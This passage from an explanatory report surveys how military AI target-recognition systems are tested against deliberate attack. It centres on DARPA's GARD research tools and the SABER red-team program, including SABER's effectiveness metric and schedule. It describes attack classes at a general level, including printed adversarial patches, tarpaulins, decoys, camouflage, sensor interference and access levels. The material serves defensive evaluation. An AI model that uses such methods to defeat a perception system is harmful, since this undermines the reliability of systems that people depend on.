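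Other official texts help mainly with vocabulary and principles. The US standards institute's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, categories that closely match the parts of a threat model. A 2023 National Academies report on testing AI for the US Air Force includes deliberate attacks among the technical risks of operational use. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 (2024) applies the principle that military AI must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. None of the three specifies which nets, patterns or budgets to use when testing a vehicle classifier. The Pentagon also has a manual for US operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoDM 5000.101 (2024).

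### From GARD to SABER

DARPA has tried to improve the evidence through two programs. It announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019 to develop defences that would withstand broad classes of attack. GARD's best-known public products are research tools, including Armory, a platform for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. These tools make experiments easier to repeat, but they don't measure how a military system performs in the field.

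The newer program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), starts from the premise that nobody has measured this. DARPA's program page, *SABER*, says the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, says earlier researchers usually had full access to the model and precise control over its input, and it treats their results as an upper bound on how well such attacks would work in practice.

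That upper bound applies only to the attacks those researchers tried. A patch may well work less often on a battlefield than in a laboratory, but laboratory results for patches don't show how much damage a tarpaulin or a row of decoys could do. DARPA was asking for proposals to fill the gap in knowledge, so it had a reason to stress how little anyone knew, but the published record supports its premise. RAND filmed a single Jeep, and the tests on complete products used commercial cars and drones.

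SABER's plan is to build a red team and have it attack complete systems in two exercises. The team will try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle in the first and make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions in the second. It may combine physical objects, computed patterns, cyberattacks and sensor interference, as long as the attack affects the AI. The plan also includes simple deception, since one slide in the program's launch presentation shows decoys and camouflage used against an infrared target-recognition system.

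The call for proposals says that the red team will get no passwords or model weights in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box". The comparison could show how much secrecy protects a real system, which RAND could only estimate with a small CIFAR-10 classifier. The FAQ also says that the exercises will examine how much stealth matters and that the red team will have to consider effects on several sensors.

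### SABER's measure of success

SABER's main metric combines damage with cost. Bastian (2025), in a presentation with the same title as the call for proposals, defines the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a lower P means more damage. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, rescaled so that they can be added together. The three θ weights sum to one. (One chart gives the drone's mission failure rate as its performance under attack. If the red team used that, a more damaging attack would get a lower R, so the mission success rate makes more sense.)

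Suppose a drone completes 90% of its missions without an attack. A computed pattern with T = 0.2 and C = 0.1 cuts this to 45%, so P is 0.5. With equal weights, R is 3 / (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 3.75. A tarpaulin with T = 0.05 and C = 0.02 cuts the success rate only to 63%, so P is 0.7 and R is 3 / (0.7 + 0.05 + 0.02) ≈ 3.9. The tarpaulin gets the higher score because it is quick and cheap, even though it lowers the success rate less.

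Including cost is sensible and fits the evidence that real attackers prefer cheap methods. But a buyer who sees only the scores 3.75 and 3.9 can't recover the success rates, and different weights could reverse the ranking. The worst-case curve keeps success rate and cost separate, and would show both attacks, each at its own budget.

The program's targets apply to the red team. Bastian wants R to rise 20% above its starting value by the third of four experiments in each exercise and 40% by the fourth. Reaching those targets would show that the team had improved, but not that any vehicle or drone was reliable enough to buy. DARPA says that making the systems more robust is outside the program's scope, although the red team will share what it learns with the teams that supply the systems.

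SABER doesn't appear to have published any results yet. It started later than planned. DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but its award notice to BAE Systems (2026), for about $3.9 million, is dated 1 February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques and take part in field tests. The 24-month plan allows four months for preparation and nine for each exercise. If it began in February, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from about June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise until about November 2027.

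The public may never see the most useful numbers, because participants need security clearances and DARPA has to approve any publication. The main measures are vehicle speed and mission success, so even full results wouldn't directly give a target classifier's error rate. The drone exercise could come closer to measuring it if the red team records which label the software gave each vehicle, what covered the vehicle and how much the cover cost.
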